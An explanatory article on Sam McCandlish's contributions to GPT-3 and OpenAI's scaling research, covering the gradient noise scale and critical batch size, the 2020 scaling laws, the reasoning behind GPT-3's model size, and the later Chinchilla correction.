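# Sam McCandlish's part in GPT-3 and OpenAI's large-model research

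## McCandlish's role at OpenAI and in the GPT-3 paper

Sam McCandlish is a theoretical physicist who moved into artificial intelligence. At OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT, he led a team studying how neural networks' performance changes as they get larger. He and 30 others co-wrote the May 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists him as a co-founder and the chief architect of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

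GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), that is ten times as many as any earlier "non-sparse" language model had. Some sparse models, built on a design called mixture of experts, had already reached 100 billion parameters, but they use only a small fraction of their parameters on any given piece of text, so they need far less arithmetic than the count suggests. Non-sparse language models, which use all their parameters all the time, had grown within a few years from 100 million parameters to 1.5 billion (GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model) and then to 17 billion.

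### Loss, compute and in-context learning

A language model works on tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts a text. At each position in the text the network gives every possible next token a probability. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and nudges the parameters so that the right token gets a higher probability the next time. The average error over a text of $T$ tokens is the loss:

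$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the network gave to the true token $x_t$ after seeing everything before it. The loss is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm, and lower is better. A network that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. A loss of 3 nats is as good as guessing among $e^3 \approx 20$ equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 7.

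Three quantities do most of the work in McCandlish's research. They are the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the compute $C$, meaning the total arithmetic spent on training. The three are linked. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives

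$$C \approx 6ND$$

Researchers usually measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Training a model with a billion parameters on ten billion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or roughly 0.7 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days, while a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters took tens.

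The last term is in-context learning, in which the user writes an instruction, some worked examples, or both into the prompt, and the model continues from there with its parameters unchanged. In 2020 the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage, was fine-tuning, in which engineers collected thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labeled examples and trained the model further on them, changing its parameters. Brown and colleagues call in-context learning "zero-shot" when the prompt holds only an instruction, "one-shot" when it also holds a single example, and "few-shot" when it holds as many examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They deliberately leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

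### From physics to OpenAI

McCandlish earned his doctorate at Stanford. According to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a profile in The Guardian, he studied quantum gravity there, the attempt to reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. The Org's *Sam McCandlish*, an undated online profile, also lists degrees in mathematics and physics from Brandeis University and a postdoctoral fellowship at Boston University. He joined OpenAI in 2018 as a Fellow, or research apprentice.

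By 2020, McCandlish led an OpenAI team that studied "the scientific principles that underlie ML [machine learning] performance and scaling". This description comes from OpenAI's press statement for NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. The statement shares the GPT-3 paper's title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and includes a one-line biography of each author. According to The Org, McCandlish built the scaling team himself and had also worked on OpenAI's AI safety team. The Org's profile still lists a job title at Anthropic that he no longer holds, and it reads like a biography he might have supplied, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the outline of his career.

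McCandlish often worked with Jared Kaplan, Tom Henighan and Dario Amodei. Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University and a research consultant for OpenAI. He had spent the first 15 years of his career as a theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, and wrote his thesis on holography, an idea from quantum gravity, so he and McCandlish came from related areas of physics. Henighan was a research engineer working on generative models, networks that produce text, images or other data. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research, and the line about him in the press statement mentions both large language models and safety techniques.

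None of these biographies lists the members of McCandlish's team. Kaplan, as an outside consultant, may not have formally belonged to it. The GPT-3 paper links him and Henighan to McCandlish by reporting that McCandlish advised them both.

### The contributions statement

McCandlish has said little in public about his part in GPT-3. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a statement at the end of the paper, in which the 31 authors list who did what. His name is in five of the statement's 26 entries.

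The entry that matters most for the history of the project is one he shares with Kaplan. The two "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and they used scaling laws to help guide decisions about how large to make the model and how much data to use. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its training data or its compute. McCandlish, Kaplan, Henighan, Amodei and others had published a set of them for language models in January 2020. A training run of several thousand petaflop/s-days is too expensive to try at several sizes, so somebody had to predict whether a model ten times larger than its predecessors would be better by enough to justify the cost. The prediction is undated, however, and since the scaling laws only helped guide the decisions, other considerations may also have influenced them.

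"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" credits McCandlish and Kaplan, in a second joint entry, with showing that "larger models learn more quickly in-context" and with systematically studying in-context learning curves, how to phrase tasks in a prompt, and evaluation methods. An in-context learning curve plots a model's accuracy on a task against the number of examples in its prompt. In an example near the start of the paper, the task is to remove random symbols from a word. Accuracy rises with the number of examples, and more steeply for large models than for small ones.

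This result did not follow from the scaling laws. The laws forecast the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text, and a lower average does not by itself guarantee that a model will get better at using examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues note that loss correlates with performance on many tasks, call it "plausible" that in-context learning would improve similarly with scale, and present GPT-3 as a test of this. Kaplan and McCandlish therefore contributed both to the forecast and to measuring an ability that the forecast did not directly cover.

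He was also one of eight people who programmed the test tasks, some of which the group invented, and the software for running them. He was one of ten who wrote the paper.

Only one of the five entries is his alone. It states that he "led the analysis of model scaling" and advised Henighan and Kaplan. This is the strongest evidence for his seniority in this line of research, and it is a little surprising, since Kaplan was the professor and first author of the scaling-law paper. McCandlish's place in the author list is consistent with that seniority, because machine-learning papers often keep the final positions for senior researchers. He is 28th of 31, followed by Alec Radford, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

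The number of entries is a poor measure of how much someone contributed, because an entry can cover anything from a single programming job to the direction of the whole project. McCandlish, Amodei and Benjamin Mann each have five, for quite different work.

### What others did

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" credits Amodei with having "designed and led the research". It credits Radford, who had developed the first GPT model, with originally demonstrating that few-shot learning occurs in language models. McCandlish and Kaplan measured how this ability, which Radford had already shown, grows with model size. The paper also describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up models of this general kind, and its acknowledgements thank Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano for early discussions about scaling language models. Kaplan and McCandlish were therefore not alone at OpenAI in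 believing that larger models would be better, but they contributed a quantitative forecast.

Others did the engineering. Tom Brown, Mann, Nick Ryder, Prafulla Dhariwal, Daniel Ziegler, Jeffrey Wu and Amodei implemented the large models and the infrastructure to train them, including ways to split one network across many processors. Brown, Amodei, Mann and Ryder ran the experiments in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Mann and Radford collected and filtered the data. Another group tuned OpenAI's computing clusters to run the largest models efficiently. McCandlish is not listed in any of these entries or in those on social effects. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, led the analysis of ethical impacts, and several colleagues studied bias and malicious use.

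### How far the credit goes

McCandlish led the scaling analysis for GPT-3, and he and Kaplan predicted, before the model existed, that it would keep improving. He did not invent GPT-3 or discover few-shot learning. Biographical notes blur such distinctions. The Hertz Foundation, for instance, calls Kaplan "instrumental in building GPT-3", but the contributions statement lists neither Kaplan nor McCandlish in its entries on implementing and training the large models, so for both of them "building" has to mean forecasting, guiding and testing.

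It is much harder to tell how the two divided the work. The contributions statement credits both of them with both scientific findings and lists their names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did more. Because 31 people had to accept the statement, it is good evidence of what colleagues were willing to put their names to, but poor evidence of who had an idea first or how long each person worked on it.

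It is less certain how much the scaling laws influenced the decision to build GPT-3. The aim given in the press statement was "to make a language model 10 times larger than any previous model". A round factor of ten sounds more like an ambition than the output of a fitted formula, and with Sutskever pressing for scale and Amodei in charge of the design, OpenAI might have built a model of about this size without any scaling laws. Or the scaling-law forecast may have been what allowed OpenAI to justify such an expensive run internally. The contributions statement is compatible with either possibility.

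The same press statement includes the remark that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling", which is odd given that McCandlish had led the paper's scaling analysis. The statement is signed "Most of the OpenAI Authors", without names, so it is unclear whether he agreed, and group texts like this one are not reliable evidence of his own opinion.

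## Measuring batch size and fitting the scaling laws

As a Fellow at OpenAI in 2018, McCandlish worked on a practical limit on training speed. At each training step, the software runs a batch of examples through the network, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. The list of these sensitivities, one number per parameter, is called the gradient. Many processors can share one batch, but the steps have to run one after another. Someone with more processors therefore wants larger batches and fewer steps, and needs to know how large a batch can get before the extra examples are wasted.

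In 2018 researchers mostly found the largest useful batch size by trial and error. Batches of thousands or tens of thousands of examples worked for image recognition, and batches of over a million worked for OpenAI's agents that played Dota 2, a team video game, but it was unclear why the limits differed so much. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei proposed a way to predict the limit from a quantity that is easy to measure during training.

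### The gradient noise scale

A batch gives an estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over all the data. The gradients of single examples point in different directions, and averaging cancels some of the differences. With $B$ examples, the variance of the estimate is $1/B$ of the variance for one example. Going from one example to two therefore halves the variance, as does going from one million to two million, but at one million the estimate may already be so close to the true gradient that adding more examples hardly changes the update.

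Where the benefit runs out depends on how noisy single examples are compared with the gradient itself. McCandlish and his co-authors call this ratio the simple noise scale:

$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here $G$ is the true gradient and $|G|^2$ is its squared length. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, and its trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the components' variances. When the batch size is $B_{\text{simple}}$, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate equals $|G|^2$.

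To connect this with training speed, they approximated the loss near the current parameters with a quadratic function and calculated how much one step of the optimal length could lower it. A batch of size $B$ achieves a fraction $B/(B+B_{\text{noise}})$ of the improvement that a noise-free gradient would give. This fraction is 50% when the batch size equals the noise scale, 80% at four times the noise scale and 99% at a hundred times.

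Strictly, $B_{\text{noise}}$ also weights the noise by the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of computation to measure. It reduces to $B_{\text{simple}}$ if the curvature is the same in every direction, an assumption that McCandlish and colleagues call unrealistic. But $B_{\text{simple}}$ takes very little computation. In a run spread over several processors, the software can compare the length of the gradient on each processor with its length after averaging across all of them, and calculate $B_{\text{simple}}$ from the difference.

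Over a whole training run, the same reasoning leads to a trade-off between the number of steps $S$ and the number of examples $E$ needed to reach a given loss:

$$\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\min}}\times\frac{E-E_{\min}}{E_{\min}}=1$$

$S_{\min}$ is the smallest number of steps that could reach that loss, with enormous batches, and $E_{\min}$ is the smallest number of examples, with tiny ones. The critical batch size is $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. Since $E = BS$, the formula splits into two simpler ones:

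$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

At the critical batch size, $B_{\text{crit}}$, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At four times that size, it needs 1.25 times the minimum steps but 5 times the minimum examples. Quadrupling the batch from the critical size therefore saves 37.5% of the steps but uses 2.5 times as much computation. The theory predicts that $B_{\text{crit}}$ will roughly equal the noise scale.

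### Tests from MNIST to Dota

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on eight tasks: four image-recognition datasets, a network that generates images, a language model, Atari games and Dota. For most of them they trained networks at many batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate (which sets the length of each step) separately for each one. They then fitted the trade-off formula to the best runs, which gave a measured critical batch size, and compared it with the noise scale from a single run. Some of the averages over training were:

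| Task | Unit | Measured critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | images | 200 | 900 |
| ImageNet (labeled photographs) | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds images) | images | 40 | 2 |
| Billion Word (language model) | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota, one against one | frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The trade-off formula fitted most tasks well. The noise scale was less accurate, being two to eight times too high for image recognition, about right for the language model, and ten times too low for one-against-one Dota. McCandlish and colleagues describe it as accurate to an order of magnitude, which is a little generous given the autoencoder, and they could not explain why the error varied between tasks. Still, the quantities themselves ranged over six orders of magnitude. The experiments would have taken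 too much compute for the full five-against-five version of Dota, so they could only compare a noise scale of 24 million with the batch size of about 8 million that the Dota team was already using.

Two patterns mattered for the later work on language. The critical batch size grew during training, from 700 to 100,000 tokens for the language model. Language models of different sizes also had about the same noise scale when they had the same loss. Larger models ended up with larger noise scales only because they reached a lower loss.

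McCandlish and colleagues cite several earlier papers that used the noise scale to choose batch sizes, and they credit Paul Christiano with initial ideas for the project. They count as their own contributions the simple link between the noise scale and training speed, and the systematic measurements.

### Later measurements in language models

The trade-off formula has held up better than the noise scale. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models at the chip company Cerebras and found that the formula fits well except at very small batch sizes. Contrary to the 2018 work, the critical batch size in their fits depends on the number of training tokens, $D$, and not on the loss or the size of the model. They cite a fit by Zhang and colleagues for a model with 302 million parameters, in which the critical batch size grows as $D^{0.47}$, so four times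 the data would allow batches about twice as large.

The noise scale did much worse in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), where Merrill, Arora and colleagues tested it on OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at various points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not raise the loss by more than 0.01. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was lower by several orders of magnitude. To explain the gap, the researchers point to the 2018 derivation, which assumes plain gradient descent and uniform curvature, whereas engineers train language models with Adam, a method that rescales the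 step for each parameter.

Their threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary, as they admit, and it may be too loose late in a long run, when another 2 billion tokens hardly lower the loss. Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice during training, and it reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also reports that large batches did little harm. With 10.4 billion training tokens and the right learning rate for each batch size, batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens gave losses within 0.004 of each other.

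Very small batches also do worse in practice than the formula implies. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that under the formula, smaller batches always save data, so a batch of one example would need the least. Schaipp fitted a law with separate terms for steps and batch size, and found that the best batch size grows as about $D^{0.57}$, regardless of model size.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, go further and argue that the formula fails for a now common schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run. In their experiments, small batches needed less data to reach a moderate loss but more data to reach a low one, which the formula does not allow. But they used the same learning rate for every batch size, while the 2018 theory assumes it is tuned separately for each, so their results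 don't clearly refute the theory.

Engineers still use the critical batch size, but they trust the details less. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) treat it as a guide to when a larger batch still helps, but not to which learning rate to use with that batch.

### The design of the scaling-law study

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues next studied how far the loss would fall if the model, the data and the compute all got bigger. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they trained many Transformers, the type of network that the GPT models use. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and the paper lists them as equal contributors.

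The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma points, a crude filter for quality. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends were much cleaner without them. Most runs used 250,000 steps with batches of about half a million tokens.

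The proportions of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with the shape of GPT-2. This made it reasonable to describe a model by a single number, $N$.

Half a million tokens was not the ideal batch size for every run, and here the 2018 work came in. Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size of their Transformers directly and found that it depended on the loss and not on the model size:

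$$B_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{2\times10^8 \text{ tokens}}{L^{1/0.21}}$$

The formula gives a critical batch size of about 1 million tokens at a loss of 3 nats, and this doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. The researchers could then estimate how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches, and compare all the runs on that basis. The noise scale roughly matched their direct measurements of the critical batch size, unlike in the later OLMo experiments. They used the direct measurements for everything that followed, so the scaling laws don't depend on the noise scale being a good estimator.

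### Three power laws

Each law describes the loss when only one of the three quantities limits it:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$L(N)$ applies to models trained nearly to convergence on plenty of data. $L(D)$ applies to large models whose training is stopped when the loss on unseen text no longer improves. $L(C)$ assumes the best model size for each compute budget, with $C$ measured in petaflop/s-days and corrected for batch size as above.

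The exponents are small, so the loss falls steadily but slowly with scale. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. Doubling the data multiplies it by 0.94, and doubling the compute by 0.97. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters (with enough data to match) or about a million times as much compute. The trends were impressively regular, holding over six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, though only a little over two in data.

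Others had found such power laws before. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues studied how the best model size grows with the amount of data, and Kaplan and colleagues describe that line of work as perhaps the closest to their own. But Hestness's group found that data should grow faster than model size, while Kaplan and colleagues found that it should grow more slowly. Hestness also commented on drafts of the 2018 batch-size paper, so McCandlish and Kaplan had early contact with this research.

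### How the fits give an allocation rule

The laws above do not directly answer the question that matters most to somebody planning a large run, which is how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training. For this, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as a function of model size and number of steps:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

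$N_c$ and $S_c$ are fitted constants, and $S$ is corrected for batch size. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. With a fixed compute budget $C = 6NBS$, a larger model gets fewer steps, so increasing $N$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the best compromise, which is to stop training when the loss is $0.077/0.76$, or about 10%, above its value at convergence. Researchers usually trained for much longer. Compared with stopping at 2%, stopping at 10% reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute.

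Because the two terms keep the same ratio at every budget, both are proportional to $L$. It follows that $N$ grows as $L^{-1/0.077}$ and $S$ as $L^{-1/0.76}$, while the critical batch size grows as $L^{-1/0.21}$. Multiplying the three gives the compute, and the share of the growth that goes to the model is

$$N \propto C^{\,p}, \qquad p = \frac{1/0.077}{1/0.077 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.76} \approx 0.68$$

Kaplan and colleagues give an exponent of 0.71 for this prediction, and 0.73 when they measure the best model size for each compute budget from the training runs (exponents here are rounded). At 0.73, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much data. Nearly all of the extra data goes into larger batches, and the number of steps rises by only about 7%.

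A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the rule's ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The rule assumes that the critical batch size depends on the loss, which Bergsma and colleagues dispute. OpenAI used these fits in planning GPT-3, and later work corrected the rule in favor of more data.

### A missing theory and a predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their laws, and called the trends with model size and compute "especially mysterious". They wrote that without a theory, it is hard to know when to trust the laws. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules, and hoped somebody would find an underlying explanation, as the behavior of molecules explains the gas law.

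Researchers have now proposed possible explanations for the power laws. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive a power law from redundancy in the data, with an exponent that depends on how redundant the data are. But they assume that the variances of the data along different directions fall off as a power law, so they assume part of what needs explaining. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still cautions that a scaling law can summarize behavior without a complete causal mechanism.

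The laws also contradict each other when extended far enough. Under the allocation rule, data grows only as about $C^{0.26}$, so according to $L(D)$ the loss can fall no faster than about $C^{-0.03}$. But $L(C)$ falls as $C^{-0.050}$, so it eventually drops below the lowest loss possible with that much data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two curves cross at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, with a model of $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They stressed that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way.

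At least one of the laws must fail at or before that point. They also guessed, more boldly, that the models would by then have extracted all the reliable information in the text, so that 1.7 nats would be roughly the unpredictability of language itself. The laws have to level off somewhere in any case, because all three formulas let the loss fall to zero, and nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

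### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 the group published a broader study, with McCandlish as last author and, again, as joint leader of the research with Kaplan. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and mathematics problems. They added a floor to the formula:

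$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the model size, the compute or the amount of data, and $x_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately for each. They interpret the constant $L_\infty$ as the randomness of the data, which no model could remove, and the power-law term as what remains to be learned.

The clearest case is images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The loss floor is about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. Getting within 1 nat would take about 1,900 petaflop/s-days, according to the fitted formula. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the same calculation gives $2.7\times10^{26}$ petaflop/s-days, which is far out of reach and also a very long extrapolation. The researchers still couldn't find a floor for language, even with GPT-3's results included.

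The best model size grew as roughly $C^{0.7}$ in every domain, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. Henighan and colleagues had not expected this similarity, which suggested that the allocation rule applied beyond text. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies shared much of their method and this time the group did not correct for the critical batch size.

The contradiction between data and compute also appeared for images. Henighan and colleagues suggested that larger models learn more from each example, until they learn everything they can from the data in a single pass. They wrote that the best balance between model size and data might change after that point.

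## Choosing GPT-3's size and checking the forecast

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, about a hundred times the compute that the 2020 scaling laws had covered. The run therefore both applied and tested McCandlish and Kaplan's work. The loss fell almost exactly as they had predicted, but their rule for dividing compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong.

### Design decisions

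Brown and colleagues connect several features of GPT-3 to the earlier papers, above all its size relative to its data. They cite the scaling-law study when they write that they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". RoBERTa-Large, a widely used language model from 2019, has 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens in training. A smaller version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters processed only 300 billion. Training each model took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days of compute.

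Kaplan and McCandlish had found that a network's exact shape hardly affects the loss, so the researchers chose GPT-3's shape to spread the work evenly over the processors. The model has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide.

Brown and colleagues measured the gradient noise scale during training to guide their choice of batch size. The smallest models used batches of 0.5 million tokens and the largest used 3.2 million. Each run started with batches of 32,000 tokens and gradually increased to its full batch size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens. This fits the 2018 finding that the critical batch size grows during training, although they don't explain the gradual increase.

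They also trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. This let them check whether the loss, and the accuracy on particular tasks, changed smoothly with size.

### What the 2020 rule gives for GPT-3's budget

Neither the scaling-law paper nor the GPT-3 paper contains a calculation that leads to 175 billion parameters. What follows is a reconstruction, not OpenAI's own arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues give the ideal model size as

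$$N = 1.3\times10^{9}\times C_{\min}^{\,0.73}$$

where $C_{\min}$ is the compute, in petaflop/s-days, that the run would need with very small batches. At the critical batch size a run uses twice that much, so $C_{\min}$ is half of 3,640, and the rule gives about 310 billion parameters. If the batches are far below the critical size, $C_{\min}$ is nearly the full 3,640, and the rule gives about 520 billion. Dividing the compute by $6N$ leaves about 170 billion tokens for the smaller of these models and 100 billion for the larger. The 2020 fits put the critical batch size for such a run at 12 million tokens or more, well above GPT-3's 3.2 million, so the rule's answer lies somewhere between the two.

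OpenAI instead chose a much smaller model, with 175 billion parameters, and roughly two to three times the data, at 300 billion tokens. The laws seem to have led OpenAI toward a far larger model than before without a matching increase in data, but they did not determine its size.

How much extra compute this departure seemed to require in 2020 depends on the batch-size assumption. Kaplan and colleagues have a formula for the extra compute that a model of the wrong size needs to reach a given loss. By that formula, GPT-3 would need about a quarter more compute if the ideal size was 310 billion parameters, which might be worthwhile because a smaller model takes less compute to run. If the ideal was 520 billion, it would need more than four times as much compute as a model of that size.

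Brown and colleagues give no reason for choosing 175 billion parameters. The only target on record is the factor of ten in their press statement. The largest earlier non-sparse model had 17 billion parameters, and ten times that is 170 billion. The exact figure probably follows from the number and width of the layers. A Transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, which comes to 174 billion for 96 layers of width 12,288. Brown and colleagues also call the model "200B" twice in the paper, so they may not have cared much about the exact number.

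Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, write that the 2020 rule helped determine GPT-3's size. They cite the GPT-3 paper for this, so their statement adds no independent evidence.

### The loss forecast

To check the forecast, Brown and colleagues plotted loss on held-out text against training compute for the eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with what they call a "slight (if any)" departure. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the curve may bend a little.

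According to the 2020 law, a hundred times more compute lowers the loss by only about a fifth. OpenAI had to commit to an expensive run before knowing whether the loss would fall even that much, and it did. Measured by raw compute, GPT-3 also came within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to contradict each other. But their estimate of that point was so uncertain that GPT-3's smooth curve rules out only the lower part of the estimated range.

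The test concerned the rate of improvement more than the exact loss, because the constants in the 2020 laws are specific to one collection of web pages and GPT-3 was trained on a different mix of text. 60% of that mix came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit.

Memorization does not explain the result either. Some of the smaller sources appeared two or three times during training, but the gap between training loss and loss on held-out text grew only slightly with model size.

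### Tests of in-context learning

The group also asked whether a lower loss would make the models better at learning from a prompt. For most tasks, it drew the prompt's examples at random from the task's training set, and varied the number of examples and the size of the model.

Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size in the zero-shot setting and faster in the few-shot setting, so larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. The average hides large differences between tasks, and Brown and colleagues warn against treating it as a rigorous benchmark.

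LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, shows the effect of size most clearly. The researchers rewrote it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several solved examples. This format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but raised GPT-3's by 10 points, to 86.4%. GPT-3 used the examples partly to infer that the answer should be a single word, which is useful but a more modest skill than learning a new task.

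GPT-3 also did very well on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that it had to answer without looking anything up. It scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% few-shot. The best fine-tuned model under the same restriction had scored 60.5%, and a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents had scored 68.0%. A bug had left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training text, but the model scored 71.3% on the TriviaQA questions with no detected overlap, so leaked questions probably don't account for the result.

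GPT-3 was clearly weak on ANLI, a test in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives about 33%. The seven smaller models stayed at chance even with examples in the prompt. GPT-3, also given examples, reached only 40.2% on the third of the test's three rounds and did little better than chance on the other two. Brown and colleagues suspect this is partly because GPT-3 is designed to read text in one direction only, while comparing two sentences may require going back over them.

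Performance on ANLI did not visibly improve from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the loss fell steadily. The scaling laws gave OpenAI good reason to expect a better model, but OpenAI could not use them to predict which tasks would improve or at what size.

### "The limits of scaling"

The press statement's remark that scaling was probably near its limits came in December 2020, after all these results. The GPT-3 paper makes a similar argument at greater length. Training on next-token prediction gives every token equal weight, regardless of importance, and a model that sees only text lacks experience of the physical world. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling prediction alone would hit limits, and they suggested learning goals from people, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adding images.

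Developers went on to use all of these methods, but they also kept scaling. Within two years Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with 530 billion parameters, and later models used far more compute than GPT-3. The remark was wrong about scale but largely right that scale would need other methods alongside it. However, continuing to add parameters while leaving the data at around 300 billion tokens proved wasteful.

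### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeated the allocation study on a larger scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across many training curves, they compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

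$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data. Substituting $D = C/6N$ and minimizing over $N$ gives

$$N \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, the exponent is about 0.5, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 rule. The 0.46 came from the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports a corrected fit that raises it to 0.51.

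At the budgets of interest, the result amounts to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. For GPT-3's compute, the alternatives (all but GPT-3 itself calculated from the published rules) look like this:

| Design | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule, very small batches | 520 billion | 100 billion | 0.2 |
| 2020 rule, critical batch size | 310 billion | 170 billion | 0.5 |
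| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

OpenAI's departure from its own rule was thus in the right direction, but small. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 12 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had only about 500 billion tokens of filtered text, so even the 51-billion-parameter design would have required more data or a lot of repetition.

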